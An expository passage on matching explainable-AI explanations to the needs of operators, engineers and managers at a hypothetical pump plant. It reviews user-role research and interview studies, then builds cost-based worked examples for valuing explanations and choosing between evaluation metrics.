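Before a plant can choose what to test, it has to know who will read each explanation and what they will do next. A score that predicts how quickly engineers find faults may not predict whether operators stop the right pump.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that the explanation people need may depend on their time, their expertise, whether the question is local or global, and what the formal problem leaves out and how serious that gap is. An operator has only minutes, but someone investigating discrimination may be willing to spend hours. Experts in a field may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one. A person with a vague worry about safety needs a different explanation from a person with a list of scenarios to check.

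These hypotheses make a good checklist for the bearing warning, with two changes. The checklist has to separate expertise in the pump from expertise in machine learning, because someone can know the pump very well and know little about machine learning. It also has to include whether the person has the power to act, because an explanation showing that the bearing will probably last until Sunday only helps someone who can move the repair to Sunday.

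In the hypothetical plant, the answers might look like this:

| Person | Knowledge of the machine | Knowledge of machine learning | Decision | Time | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | How this pump normally behaves | Little | Stop the pump or keep running | Minutes | Can stop the pump |
| Engineer, day shift | How bearings fail | Some | Which part to inspect or replace | Hours | Can open the machine and order parts |
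| Engineer, night duty | How bearings fail | Some | Stop the pump or keep running | Minutes | Can stop the pump |
| Manager | What a stoppage costs | Little | Whether to keep the warning system | Weeks | Can change the budget |

The engineer appears twice because an engineer on night duty has to make the operator's decision in the few minutes an operator has. If the plant assigned screens by job title, that engineer would see a detailed analysis of vibration frequencies when they urgently need to know whether the motor will last until morning.

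### Roles and kinds of knowledge

Many classifications of users start from roles. In 2018, Tomsett and colleagues distinguished six roles: people who create a system, people who operate it, "executors" who make decisions based on its outputs, people affected by those decisions, people whose data trained the system, and examiners such as auditors. The person running the pump is both an operator and an executor in this scheme.

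In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, some of the same researchers (Preece, Harborne and colleagues) sorted people by why they want an explanation. Developers want to test and debug a system, and theorists want to understand how AI works. Ethicists want assurance that a system is fair and that someone is accountable for it. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. Preece and colleagues suggest that developers and theorists mainly ask whether a system is built right, so they look for explanations of its inner workings. Users and ethicists mainly ask whether it is the right system, and may get more from explanations that use similar past cases. Preece and colleagues admit that this division risks overgeneralising.

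The distinction between developers and users is useful, but it doesn't help with the plant's main problem, because operators, engineers and managers are all users. In an example from Preece and colleagues, the users of an insurance company's AI tool include the staff who work with it, the company's director and its clients.

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue that classifying people by role confuses what they know with what they need. A doctor and a patient can both be "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they probably need very different explanations. Novice-to-expert scales leave out much of what people learn from experience. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge and needs separately.

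In their scheme, *formal* knowledge comes from theory, *instrumental* knowledge from using tools, and *personal* knowledge from experience. Each can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider surroundings. In the plant, an engineer may know the theory of bearing wear, and a technician may know how to use a vibration analyser. An operator may know that this pump always shakes after a restart, so perhaps only the operator would realise that this morning's reading is normal.

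Needs have three levels: long-term goals, shorter-term objectives and immediate tasks. The operator and the engineer share the goal of avoiding breakdowns. The operator's objective is to deal with today's warning, and the engineer's might be to find out which sensors need replacing. One immediate task for both is to check whether the vibration reading is believable, so the same display could serve them both.

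People with the same job can also need different displays. Suppose one operator spent twelve years fitting bearings, and another moved over from the packing line last spring. Both have to make the same decision, with the same time and authority. The former fitter may be able to judge how urgent a fault is from a sentence that names the damaged ring of the bearing, but the newcomer would need an explanation of what the damage means for the next few hours.

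Suresh and colleagues applied their scheme to 58 papers about explanation systems or their users, and found that it could describe them consistently. This shows that the scheme is flexible, but not that designers who use it produce better explanations. The scheme also allows more combinations than a plant could investigate. A reasonable compromise is to use job titles to find people, and then ask each person what they know and what they have to decide. Researchers recruiting for an experiment should record the same details, because people with the same job title could differ greatly in both.

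### Interviews at a plastics manufacturer

In *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022) asked people at the German company REHAU what they would want from a planned AI assistant. The assistant would suggest machine settings for making plastic edging strips. In one step, a machine melts plastic and presses it into shape, and operators control the pressure through eight settings. The proposed model consists of if-then rules, each applying to a certain range of conditions.

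Heider and colleagues prepared seven questions. Three would apply to almost any model: how much explanation people want, how people in the same role differ, and what they want to know about the model's training. The other four concern rules, such as how many a person can handle and how complicated their conditions can be. After a pilot interview with the company's Director of Smart Factory, they interviewed four other people for about 45 minutes each. One was a process engineer and supervisor, one managed recycling and plant optimisation at another site, and two worked in the company's data department.

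| Role | Explanations wanted | Interest in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Two or three sentences, on request, perhaps with pictures | Only the rules that apply now, at most about four |
| Team leader | Text, with graphs where useful | Mainly the rules that apply now |
| Production manager | Overall performance, and reasons for errors | Little interest in single predictions |
| Process engineer | Varied and detailed tools, especially when something has gone wrong | The whole model, with at most 15 to 20 rules for this machine |
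| Data scientist | Detailed explanations, including formulas | Statistical tests of the model, which could be opaque if it performed much better |

The differences are plausible, but none of the four interviewees was working as an operator. The first two had started their careers as operators, and the data staff had worked with operators. The company had also not yet built the assistant, so the interviewees had to imagine how they and their colleagues would use it.

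Second-hand accounts of what people need can be wrong. The director thought that perhaps only data scientists would want to analyse the whole model, but the process engineer explained that engineers need to do so too. Former operators may similarly misjudge what today's operators want.

The interviewees also disagreed about operators. One thought that operators would trust the assistant more if they knew which production lines had supplied the data and who had built the model. The other former operator expected them not to ask as long as the suggestions worked. Operators at the first plant seemed to want explanations much more often than those at the second, where one person may run several lines. Heider and colleagues cannot tell whether the difference reflects the work or just the two people they asked. If it reflects the work, screens designed for a plant where each operator watches one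 pump would not suit a plant where one operator watches ten.

The process engineer said that tailoring explanations too closely to each person would make it harder for team leaders and engineers to help when operators get stuck and call them. With the pump, for example, the engineer would find it harder to help if the operator saw a sentence about overheating and the engineer saw a chart without temperature on it. Their displays can differ in detail, but both should identify the same warning and the same main readings.

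In the interviews, process engineers also described a use that nobody had planned for. They wanted to study the model to improve production itself, for instance by changing the equipment or the chemical mixture. In the bearing plant, an engineer might use a global explanation to discover that bearings wear faster after a certain kind of repair. Developers who ask only about the decision to stop the pump would miss this need.

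### Operators in power stations and mines

Interviews with people who have a working prototype in front of them provide better evidence. The EU-funded EXPLAIN project (2022 to 2025) built and tested several prototypes and reported its results in a guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*.

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a prototype dashboard for finding the causes of unusual readings at the Boxberg power station in Germany. It combined feature importance, similar past events, a comparison of actual with normal values, and other information about the situation. The operators rated feature importance most helpful because it would guide a colleague in the field to the fault. They also liked the comparison with normal values, which they otherwise had to make by hand, and the similar past events, especially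 when logbook entries suggested a solution. They wanted the AI to alert them but not to act, and preferred to open the dashboard only when they needed it.

This agrees with the REHAU interviews about showing explanations on request, but not about their form. The two former operators at REHAU said graphs and dashboards were no use to operators. At Boxberg, the developers added sentences only after the evaluation, so the operators' ratings do not show whether they would have preferred text. The guidebook also reports the ratings only in words such as "very helpful", so it is hard to tell how much the ratings differed between options.

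The Boxberg result also goes against a common complaint about attributions. According to *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on industrial workers and AI, data scientists can interpret the explanations that methods such as SHAP produce, but operators can rarely act on them. Its example is a system that estimates how tired a worker is. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, which does not tell operators what to do. In a power station, however, a sensor's name also shows where to send someone. An attribution is therefore more useful when its inputs correspond to places or parts that people can inspect. "Vibration at the motor-side bearing" would help more than a statistic calculated from twelve sensors, even if both had the same faithfulness score.

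At a mine, operators tried a prototype that forecast the result of flotation, a process for separating minerals from ore. They found an overview of the sensor readings more useful than a list of the available models. Some had trouble with the band showing the forecast's uncertainty. Past cases were helpful in principle but confusing on the screen, because the old curves lay on top of the current ones. Asking operators only whether they wanted past cases would not have revealed this problem.

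The project's researchers also noticed that operators reason about causes, while feature importance often reflects correlations. If an explanation shows that motor current contributed heavily to the bearing model's prediction, an operator may conclude that the high current is damaging the bearing, when the worn bearing may instead be making the motor work harder. Asking people to say what an explanation means in their own words would reveal this misunderstanding.

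Other proposals match each role with a type of explanation in advance. *Towards an MLOps Architecture for XAI in Industrial Applications* (Faubel, Woudsma and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the EXPLAIN project, suggests feature importance for vibration analysts, who want to know what led to a prediction, and counterfactuals for pulp mill operators, who may want to know why the system did not recommend the action they expected. The reasoning makes sense, but the Boxberg operators found both kinds helpful for different parts of their work. The choice seems to depend on the question being asked, and the same person may ask several within an hour.

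Mendoza, Sabol and Hoffer, in *On the Importance of User Role-Tailored Explanations in Industry 5.0*, pay more attention to time. Drawing on talks with industrial partners, they describe a machine operator who has little time and needs to catch only obvious errors, a field expert who checks the model against knowledge of the process, and an AI expert who has to find out why predictions are wrong. They propose imitating the original model with a decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Explanations from a short tree would be simple, and they would become more detailed as the tree grew longer.

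This has a serious drawback because short trees imitate the model less accurately. If the plant gave its operators the shortest tree, the people with the least time to check an explanation would get the least faithful one. It is safer to calculate the explanation once, as accurately as possible, and show the operator only the most important part. The REHAU interviewees suggested something similar when they said the full set of rules could be large as long as only a few applied to the current case.

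### How to ask

The EXPLAIN researchers found it hard to collect requirements because few industrial users had worked with mature AI systems. They recommend starting with the existing work: what the process is, what can go wrong, what support operators get from current systems, and whether those systems are always right. They also turn each need into a question a user might ask, such as "Has it happened before?" or "Where is the anomaly coming from?" These questions are more precise than a request for "transparency", and a developer can later test whether people can answer them using the explanation.

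In the pump plant, an interviewer could take the last five warnings and ask the operator, for each one, what they looked at first, whom they called, and what would have made them decide differently. If the operator always started by walking over to listen to the pump, an explanation on a control-room screen might come too early to be useful. The engineer and the manager should go through the same five warnings, because differences between the three accounts are likely to show what each person doesn't know.

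The interviewer also has to distinguish the model from the explanation. The EXPLAIN researchers found that designers make this distinction, while operators often do not. An operator who complains that the explanation is wrong may mean that the warning was false. Operators also tend to turn the conversation to the process itself, which helps developers collect needs but makes it harder to check whether people understood a forecast.

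### Whether expertise changes the effect

Even careful interviews only record what people believe will help them. To find out whether an explanation works differently for experts and beginners, researchers have to compare the two groups directly, which few experiments do.

In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Bayer, Lohr and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with professional experience in AI rated a language model's answers for both the developer and the worker role. The developer ratings were higher and more consistent. Because the same people rated for both roles, this cannot show that real developers and workers react differently. It may just mean that AI professionals find it harder to agree on what a worker would want. The ratings covered only how the answers were presented, because Bayer and colleagues had already checked the facts.

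Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, recruited eleven experts, mostly instructors, who had an average of 15 years' operational experience, and ten students who were about to finish their training. A program proposed route changes to keep aircraft apart. One version showed only the proposed routes and instructions, while the other showed a heatmap of the routes the program had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. Every participant used both versions, in varying order.

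Brain recordings indicated a lower mental workload with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and participants said they were more willing to use it (p = 0.048). Neither effect differed detectably between experts and students. In the interviews, however, students generally preferred the heatmap, while experts ended up favouring the version without it. The experts worried that the heatmap would clutter the display and hide critical information. Participants saw more use for it in training and planning than in live control.

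The effects of the heatmap are uncertain. Cartocci and colleagues tested four outcomes, and neither of the two positive results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. With only 21 participants, they could also have missed a real difference between the groups. They did not report how quickly or how well the controllers resolved conflicts, so the lower workload is hard to interpret. The heatmap may have made the problem easier to understand, or led people to examine the proposal less closely. The clearest result is that experts and students had different opinions of the tool, but this does not show that either group worked better with one version.

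In *Tell me more, tell me more*, Förster, Broder and colleagues (2024) measured opinions and performance separately. They asked 573 people recruited online to guess whether street pictures came from Berlin, Hamburg, Tel Aviv or Jerusalem. After each guess, participants saw the answer of an AI model that was right 88 percent of the time. About half of them also saw a LIME explanation, which marked the parts of the picture that most influenced the model's answer, such as red-brick buildings in Hamburg. Participants never learned the true answer. Förster and colleagues counted anyone who had visited Germany or Israel as having prior knowledge.

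The table shows how much the explanations added. The two ratings are in units of the typical spread between people. The last two rows are calculated from the published estimates.

| Effect of explanations | No earlier visit | At least one visit |
|---|---|---|
| How informative the AI's feedback seemed | +0.29 | +0.03 |
| How much people felt they had learned | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Correct guesses out of 10 | about +0.2 | about +0.3 |

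Only the two ratings by people who had not visited before reached the usual threshold of statistical significance. People with prior knowledge found the explanations uninformative, yet their scores rose at least as much as those of the other group. Förster and colleagues had expected less knowledgeable people to improve more. If these results held in the plant, a survey would suggest that explanations help only new operators, while a test of operators' decisions might show no such difference between new and experienced operators.

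But the gains in scores are small enough to be due to chance. Förster and colleagues also inferred the role of prior knowledge mainly from which effects were significant in each group, which is weaker evidence than directly testing the difference between groups. Having visited a country is also a crude measure of knowledge. More than 40 percent of the participants came from Germany, and people learn little about the difference between Tel Aviv and Jerusalem by living there. A plant could measure knowledge better with a short test, such as asking operators to judge a few past cases before they see any explanations.

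These experiments support asking experts and beginners separately what they want, because their preferences can differ a great deal. They do not yet show that giving each group its own kind of explanation would improve its performance. To test this, the plant would have to give both kinds of explanation to both groups and check whether new operators perform better with one and veterans with the other.

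### The audiences in standards and law

Official documents identify the audiences for explanations only in broad terms. In its voluntary *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks for explanations that their intended audience can understand, and notes that developers and end users may need different ones. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification with lower status than a full international standard, covers different stakeholders' aims for explanations and mentions academia, industry, policymakers and end users. A company can follow either document and still have to work out how an operator's needs differ from a manager's.

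Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for "deployers" to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, which in the plant would normally be the company. The EXPLAIN Project quotes an earlier wording, with "users" in place of "deployers". Article 14 is more directly relevant to operators, since it requires that the people a company assigns to oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly.

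The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A bearing model that only helps schedule repairs may not count as high-risk. The rules are more likely to cover a bearing model that serves as a safety component, for example in a public water supply.

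## Building a metric for each role

Since laws and standards leave the details open, each company has to decide what a good explanation should achieve for its own operators, engineers and managers. A plant can do this in four steps:

1. Name the decision the person has to make.
2. List the possible actions and what each one costs in each situation.
3. Choose the outcome to measure, such as the average cost of an alarm.
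4. Choose a cheaper proxy for that outcome, and check that it predicts the outcome for people in that role.

Starting with the decision keeps developers from picking a score just because it is easy to calculate. Different uses call for different properties. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that an explanation for a regulator's audit should above all be robust, while one for interactive debugging should be quick to compute. The 2021 paper *How to choose an Explainability Method?* argues that no general rule translates people's needs into properties of explanations, so someone has to work out the connection for each use and document the reasons.

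### The operator's decision

Suppose stopping the pump costs 10,000 euros, whether or not the bearing is failing. Keeping the pump running after a false alarm costs nothing. If the alarm is real, the bearing seizes and damages the motor, which costs 50,000 euros. In past records, 30 percent of alarms were real. From here on, costs are in thousands of euros.

An operator who knows only these figures should stop at every alarm, because stopping costs 10 and running has an expected cost of 0.30 × 50 = 15. Running is cheaper only if the chance of a real fault is below 10/50, or 20 percent.

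Now suppose an explanation divides the alarms into two halves. In one half, only vibration has risen, and 5 percent of the alarms are real. In the other, both vibration and temperature have risen, and 55 percent are real. In the low-risk half, running costs 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average, so the operator should keep running. In the high-risk half, running would cost 0.55 × 50 = 27.5 on average, so the operator should stop and pay 10. The average cost across both halves is (2.5 + 10) / 2 = 6.25, so the explanation is worth 10 − 6.25 = 3.75 per alarm.

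All of this value comes from alarms where the explanation changes the decision. If the two halves had contained 25 and 35 percent real alarms, the operator would still have stopped every time, and the explanation would have been worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing if the probability on the screen already separated the two halves, or if a veteran operator could tell them apart without it.

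### Three values of one explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, turn this kind of calculation into a general framework. They describe a decision by its possible actions a, the possible states of the world s, the probability of each state, and a utility u(a, s) that measures how good each action is in each state. For the pump, the utility is the cost with a minus sign. If V is the information available, then

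R_V = E[max over a of E[u(a, s) | V]]

R_V is the average utility of an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each state goes with each piece of information and always picks the best action. With no information about the particular alarm, this is R_∅ = −10. With the explanation Z alone, it is R_Z = −6.25. The framework defines three values:

theoretic value = R_X − R_∅

human-complementary value = R_X − R_H

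behavioural value = B₁ − B₀

X stands for all the readings and H for the decisions people make without the explanation. B₁ is the average utility that real people achieve with the explanation, and B₀ is the average they achieve without it.

The *theoretic value* is the same for SHAP and LIME because its formula does not include the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the readings gains nothing from an explanation computed from those readings and the model's output, because the explanation contains no new information. People benefit from explanations only because they can't extract everything from the readings themselves, so the theoretic value is the most that any explanation could achieve for this decision.

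Suppose perfect use of the readings would split the high-risk half into a group with a 10 percent chance of a real fault (20 percent of all alarms) and a group with an 85 percent chance (30 percent of all alarms). Running would then also be best in the first group. The average cost would fall to 5.25, and the theoretic value would be 4.75. The explanation's share of this value, R_Z − R_∅, is the 3.75 calculated earlier. The operator could get the remaining 1.00 only by looking at the readings too.

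The *human-complementary value* of an explanation leaves out what people already know. Guo and colleagues calculate R_H by giving the ideal decision-maker only the decisions people made. The explanation's value is then R_H∪Z − R_H, the improvement from adding the explanation to those decisions.

| Value per alarm, in thousands of euros | Newcomer who always stops | Veteran who can tell the halves apart |
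|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Explanation's own share | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Human-complementary value | 4.75 | 1.00 |
| Explanation's own share | 3.75 | 0 |

The veteran could still improve by 1.00, but only with a better explanation. R_H also measures what people can tell from the readings, not how well they act. An operator who ran the pump in the high-risk half and stopped it in the low-risk half would have the same R_H as the veteran, because an ideal observer could do the opposite of what that operator did.

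Measuring the *behavioural value* requires an experiment that randomly assigns who sees the explanation. Suppose newcomers who see it stop at every high-risk alarm but trust it enough to keep running after only 60 percent of the low-risk ones. Their average cost is 7.75, so the behavioural value is 2.25, or 60 percent of the 3.75 that the explanation could save.

The missing 1.50 could have two causes, which Guo and colleagues treat separately. People may form the wrong belief from the evidence, or they may form the right belief but choose the wrong action. To tell these apart, the researcher could ask the newcomers how likely a fault is. If they answer 40 percent for a low-risk alarm, the explanation isn't clear enough. If they answer 5 percent and stop anyway, a clearer explanation will not help much, but training might.

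The behavioural value can be negative or exceed the theoretic value. If operators without the explanation always kept running, they would lose 15 per alarm. If the explanation then led them to the best decisions, its behavioural value would be 8.75. But they could gain 5.00 of that just from being told how often alarms are real and what a wrecked motor costs. Guo and colleagues regard such a result as a sign of a badly designed test.

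### What the framework shows on real data

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments with people. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left plenty of room for improvement. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar examples raised it by 8. In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained, and their effects on accuracy ranged from a 2-point loss to a 1-point gain.

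Guo and colleagues write that the framework would have predicted the second result before anyone ran the experiment. This is plausible, but they already knew the result when they did the analysis. In the first experiment, heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 10 that overlaps widely with the one for LIME. The framework can show that people had room to improve, but it does not explain why random highlights helped them almost as much as real ones.

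In a third example, the task was to tell whether a model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed the one to five most important features found by a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but accuracy improved by only 2 points with three and 4 points with five. Guo and colleagues see this as a sign that decision-makers need help, such as training, to use the explanations. However, the decision-maker was a language model, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do.

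The framework's three values need data that is progressively harder to collect, so the plant can start with the easiest. It can estimate the theoretic value from its records alone. For the human-complementary value, it also needs operators' decisions without explanations, which it may already have in its logbooks. Only the behavioural value requires an experiment with explanations, and the plant can skip it if either of the other values is close to zero.

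A low value for the explanation's own share is a weaker reason to give up on the explanation. Guo and colleagues point out that a statement containing no information about the particular case can still help people use what they know. For example, a note on the screen that the model often raises false alarms after a restart is the same every day, so its own share is zero, but it could prompt an operator who has just restarted the pump to discount the warning. Guo and colleagues therefore disagree with Fok and Weld, who argued that explanations help with decisions only if people can use them to verify the AI's recommendation. The Siemens workers may have done so well because they could verify their heatmaps against a reference board, but verification need not be the only way an explanation can help.

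Operators may also know things that the sensors don't record, such as the sound of the pump. R_X is then too low to serve as a ceiling. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether adding people's decisions to the readings improves the ideal decision-maker's result, and using the combined figure if it does.

### Few failures and uncertain costs

The plant's nine recorded failures are too few to calculate R_X reliably from its own records. If every morning's readings are unique, a program that looks them up in the records will appear to identify exactly which bearings failed, and R_X will look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on cases they had held back. With nine failures, even ten groups would leave most groups with one failure or none. The plant would have to combine its records with those of similar pumps or ask engineers to estimate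 the probabilities.

The costs may be uncertain too. In the pump example, the value of the explanation depends on the cost of a real fault, C:

| Cost of a real fault, C | Value of the explanation per alarm |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0 |
| 40 | 4.00 |
| 50 | 3.75 |
| 80 | 3.00 |
| 200 | 0 |

If a fault costs only 15, the operator should always keep running, and if it costs 200 or more, the operator should always stop, whatever the explanation shows. Guo and colleagues propose calculating the explanation's value for every possible balance of costs and reporting the lowest. Over the whole range, the lowest value would be zero for this explanation, as it would be for most imperfect ones. Restricting the range to costs that people at the plant consider realistic is more useful. If they agree that a wrecked motor costs between 40 and 80, the explanation is worth at least 3.00, and they don't need to agree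 on an exact cost.

### Where the engineer should look

Once the pump has stopped, the engineer has to find the fault. Suppose there are three suspect parts, and each takes two hours to inspect. The explanation ranks the parts by suspicion. In past cases, the faulty part was ranked first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and third 20 percent. An engineer who follows the ranking needs on average

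0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 3.4 hours

The explanation should be compared with the order the engineer would have chosen without it. It saves 0.6 hours over a random order, which would take (2 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 4 hours on average, but an experienced engineer does not search in random order. If the engineer's own order also takes 3.4 hours on average, the explanation saves nothing.

A natural proxy is the average rank of the faulty part, which is 1.7 here. A developer can calculate it from repair records without asking any engineers. It is a better measure than the share of cases in which the faulty part comes first, though that share is the more obvious choice. A method that ranked the faulty part first in 55 percent of cases, second in 10 percent and third in 35 percent would have a higher share, but the search would take 3.6 hours. With only nine recorded failures, even the average rank is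 imprecise. Its standard error would correspond to about half an hour of searching, almost as much as the explanation saves.

Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, suggest a similar measure for nurses who have to decide which patient gets an intensive-care bed. Researchers would count correct choices and also record how far down the correct ranking the chosen patient was. This would distinguish near misses from serious mistakes, which a simple count of errors can't do.

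The average rank fails as a proxy if the inspections take different amounts of time. Suppose the most suspect part has a 50 percent chance of being faulty and takes six hours to inspect, while the other two have chances of 30 and 20 percent and take one hour each. Inspecting them in order of suspicion takes 6.7 hours on average. Starting with the two quick inspections takes 4.7 hours. The engineer therefore needs the probabilities as well as the ranking, and the plant should measure the hours directly.

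### Whether the manager should buy sensors

The manager has to decide whether to replace the pump's sensors. New ones cost 90 and would save 5 for each false alarm they prevent. The plant expects 40 alarms over the sensors' lifetime. Drift, a gradual loss of accuracy in the old sensors, causes either 50 or 10 percent of the alarms, and the manager considers both equally likely. The new sensors would therefore save either 100 or 20. The average saving is 60, which is less than the price, so the manager should not buy them.

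Explaining one alarm doesn't change this. If the explanation shows that drift caused this morning's alarm, the chance that drift causes half of all alarms rises from 50 to 83 percent, and the expected saving rises to about 87. That is still below 90, so the explanation would be worth nothing to the manager even if it were perfectly faithful.

A summary of many alarms, however, is worth 5 if it reveals the true share. The manager then buys the sensors when the share is 50 percent, for a net gain of 10, and otherwise keeps the old ones; the two cases are equally likely. Explanations of just two alarms are worth 0.9. Drift causes both only 13 percent of the time, but when it does, the expected saving is about 97 and the manager should buy.

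A suitable proxy is how accurately the summary estimates the share of alarms due to drift, which the plant can check by recalibrating some sensors. The summary can be approximate, but buying makes sense only if the manager is at least 87.5 percent sure that the higher share is correct.

| Role | Decision | Outcome to measure | Value of the explanation | Possible proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Stop or keep running | Cost per alarm | 3.75 thousand euros per alarm | How well it separates real from false alarms |
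| Engineer | Which part to inspect first | Hours until the fault is found | 0.6 hours per search | Average rank of the faulty part |
| Manager | Buy new sensors or not | Savings minus price | 5 thousand euros, once | Error in the estimated share of alarms due to drift |

None of the three proxies is a general measure of faithfulness or brevity, although an unfaithful explanation would probably do badly on all of them. The plant still has to check each proxy with people, because operators might ignore an explanation that separates the alarms perfectly, and engineers might not follow the ranking.

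This approach suits decisions that recur and have known costs. It is harder to apply when a lawyer wants to establish responsibility after an accident. It also treats each decision separately, so it misses what people learn from explanations. An explanation that does not change today's decision may still help the operator recognise the next fault unaided.

### Adding up scores

Many developers skip these steps and combine several general scores into one, using weights that are supposed to reflect each role's needs. For example, method A might score 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.3 for brevity, while method B scores 0.6 and 0.8.

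| Weights for faithfulness and brevity | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The first pair of weights might represent an engineer and the second an operator. Method A wins whenever the weight on faithfulness is above 0.625, so anyone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can decide which method wins.

The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, method B wins 0.69 to 0.63 on the original scores. If a developer stretches each scale so that the better method gets 1 and the worse one 0, method A wins 0.55 to 0.45. The selection program in *Why Should I Choose You?* (2022) lets the user set the weights and rescales the scores using earlier results, so that no metric dominates. This is sensible, but the effect of a 0.55 weight can then change whenever those earlier results change.

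*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) warns that averaging scores also hides disagreements between metrics and lets a single extreme value decide the outcome. It recommends taking the median of several standardised scores and then ranking the methods. Ranks are more robust, but they don't show how large the differences are, so a method that is slightly less faithful can lose as many places as one that is usually wrong.

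### Who sets the weights

In many proposals, the researchers set the weights themselves. Mestre, Albert and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space*, rate five kinds of explanation for a bank's fraud-detection system from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They combine the ratings into separate scores for compliance officers, users and developers. The users' score is 0.6 times comprehensibility plus 0.4 times actionability. After adjusting for context, they add the three scores with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Rules extracted from the model score highest, at 3.90, followed by SHAP at 3.82 and counterfactuals at 3.80.

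These differences are too small to mean much. The ratings come from the literature and expert judgement, and raising SHAP's comprehensibility from 3 to 4 would bring its total to 4.09 and put it first. The users' score gives no weight to fidelity, so an explanation that misrepresented the model could still get the maximum score if it was easy to follow and suggested an action. Mestre and colleagues call their weights first approximations and say that studies with fraud analysts and compliance officers are still needed. Despite the word "empirical" in the title, they did not test the explanations on anyone, and the bank's system is a representative profile, not a particular installation.

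Another option is to calculate the weights from the scores. *A Unified Framework for Evaluating and Enhancing the Transparency of Explainable AI* (2024) gives more weight to criteria on which the methods differ more, then adjusts the result using experts' priorities. In the example with methods A and B, its formula would give faithfulness a weight of 0.16 and brevity 0.84 before that adjustment, because A and B differ more in brevity. But a large difference in brevity doesn't make brevity important, and if all the available methods were equally unfaithful, the formula would give faithfulness no weight.

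Researchers can also ask people which criteria matter. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) surveyed experts in explainable AI and online workers about how important various criteria are for different purposes. Experts and end users disagreed about some criteria, so the weights would depend partly on whom a developer asked. People who say they value faithfulness may also fail to notice when an explanation lacks it. For decision support, Liao and colleagues also propose a more direct test, in which people try to tell from an explanation when the model's prediction is uncertain. This would be a reasonable proxy for the operator, who most needs to know when not to trust the alarm.

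Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue instead from the purpose of the explanation, and point out that brevity is not essential for debugging. Their example is a counterfactual that changes ten facts about a heart patient, eight of them about the patient's job. Its length reveals that the model gives too much importance to work, which a shorter explanation might have hidden. Their table of needs is less helpful for separating roles, because for trust, moral values and legal requirements it lists the same six properties for organisations, experts and lay people. Faithfulness is not among those properties.

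*Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) collects similar priorities from earlier research, such as putting faithfulness before simplicity for audits and robustness before faithfulness for counterfactual reasoning. It proposes a method that generates the best explanation for a given balance of properties. Someone still has to choose the balance, but developers can then set it directly instead of picking whichever existing method comes closest.

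The most defensible weights would come from measured outcomes. Suppose tests with operators showed that raising faithfulness by 0.1 saves 0.4 per alarm and raising brevity by 0.1 saves 0.2. Faithfulness should then have twice the weight of brevity, and method A would narrowly win. These tests would be expensive, and the ratio might not hold outside the range tested. But once the plant has measured what each explanation saves, it can choose between the tested explanations by comparing their savings directly, without weights.

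### Minimum requirements

A weighted sum allows a high score on one property to make up for a failure on another, which is often wrong. The bank's system has to finish within 200 milliseconds, but the extracted rules that ranked first can't be ready in that time. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that their score can't express such a hard limit and recommend SHAP for live transactions instead.

A plant could set minimum requirements and compare only the methods that meet them. If faithfulness must be at least 0.7, only method A qualifies, however brief method B is. If the minimum is 0.5, both qualify and the plant can choose the briefer one. Stumpf and colleagues recommend a similar sequence, checking that an explanation is technically correct before testing it on people.

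The minimum is also a judgement, but the plant can sometimes derive it from the costs. Suppose the operator's explanation assigns an alarm to the wrong half with probability e, regardless of whether the fault is real. The share of real faults among alarms labelled low-risk rises to 0.05 + 0.5e, and the value of the explanation becomes

value per alarm = 3.75 − 12.5e

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the explanation is worth 2.50. At 30 percent it is worth nothing, and above that rate operators would do better to ignore it and stop at every alarm. If providing and reading the explanation costs 1.00 per alarm, the limit falls to 22 percent. The plant can discuss a limit like this much more easily than a weight of 0.8, because everyone can see what happens when an explanation exceeds it.

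### Conflicts between roles

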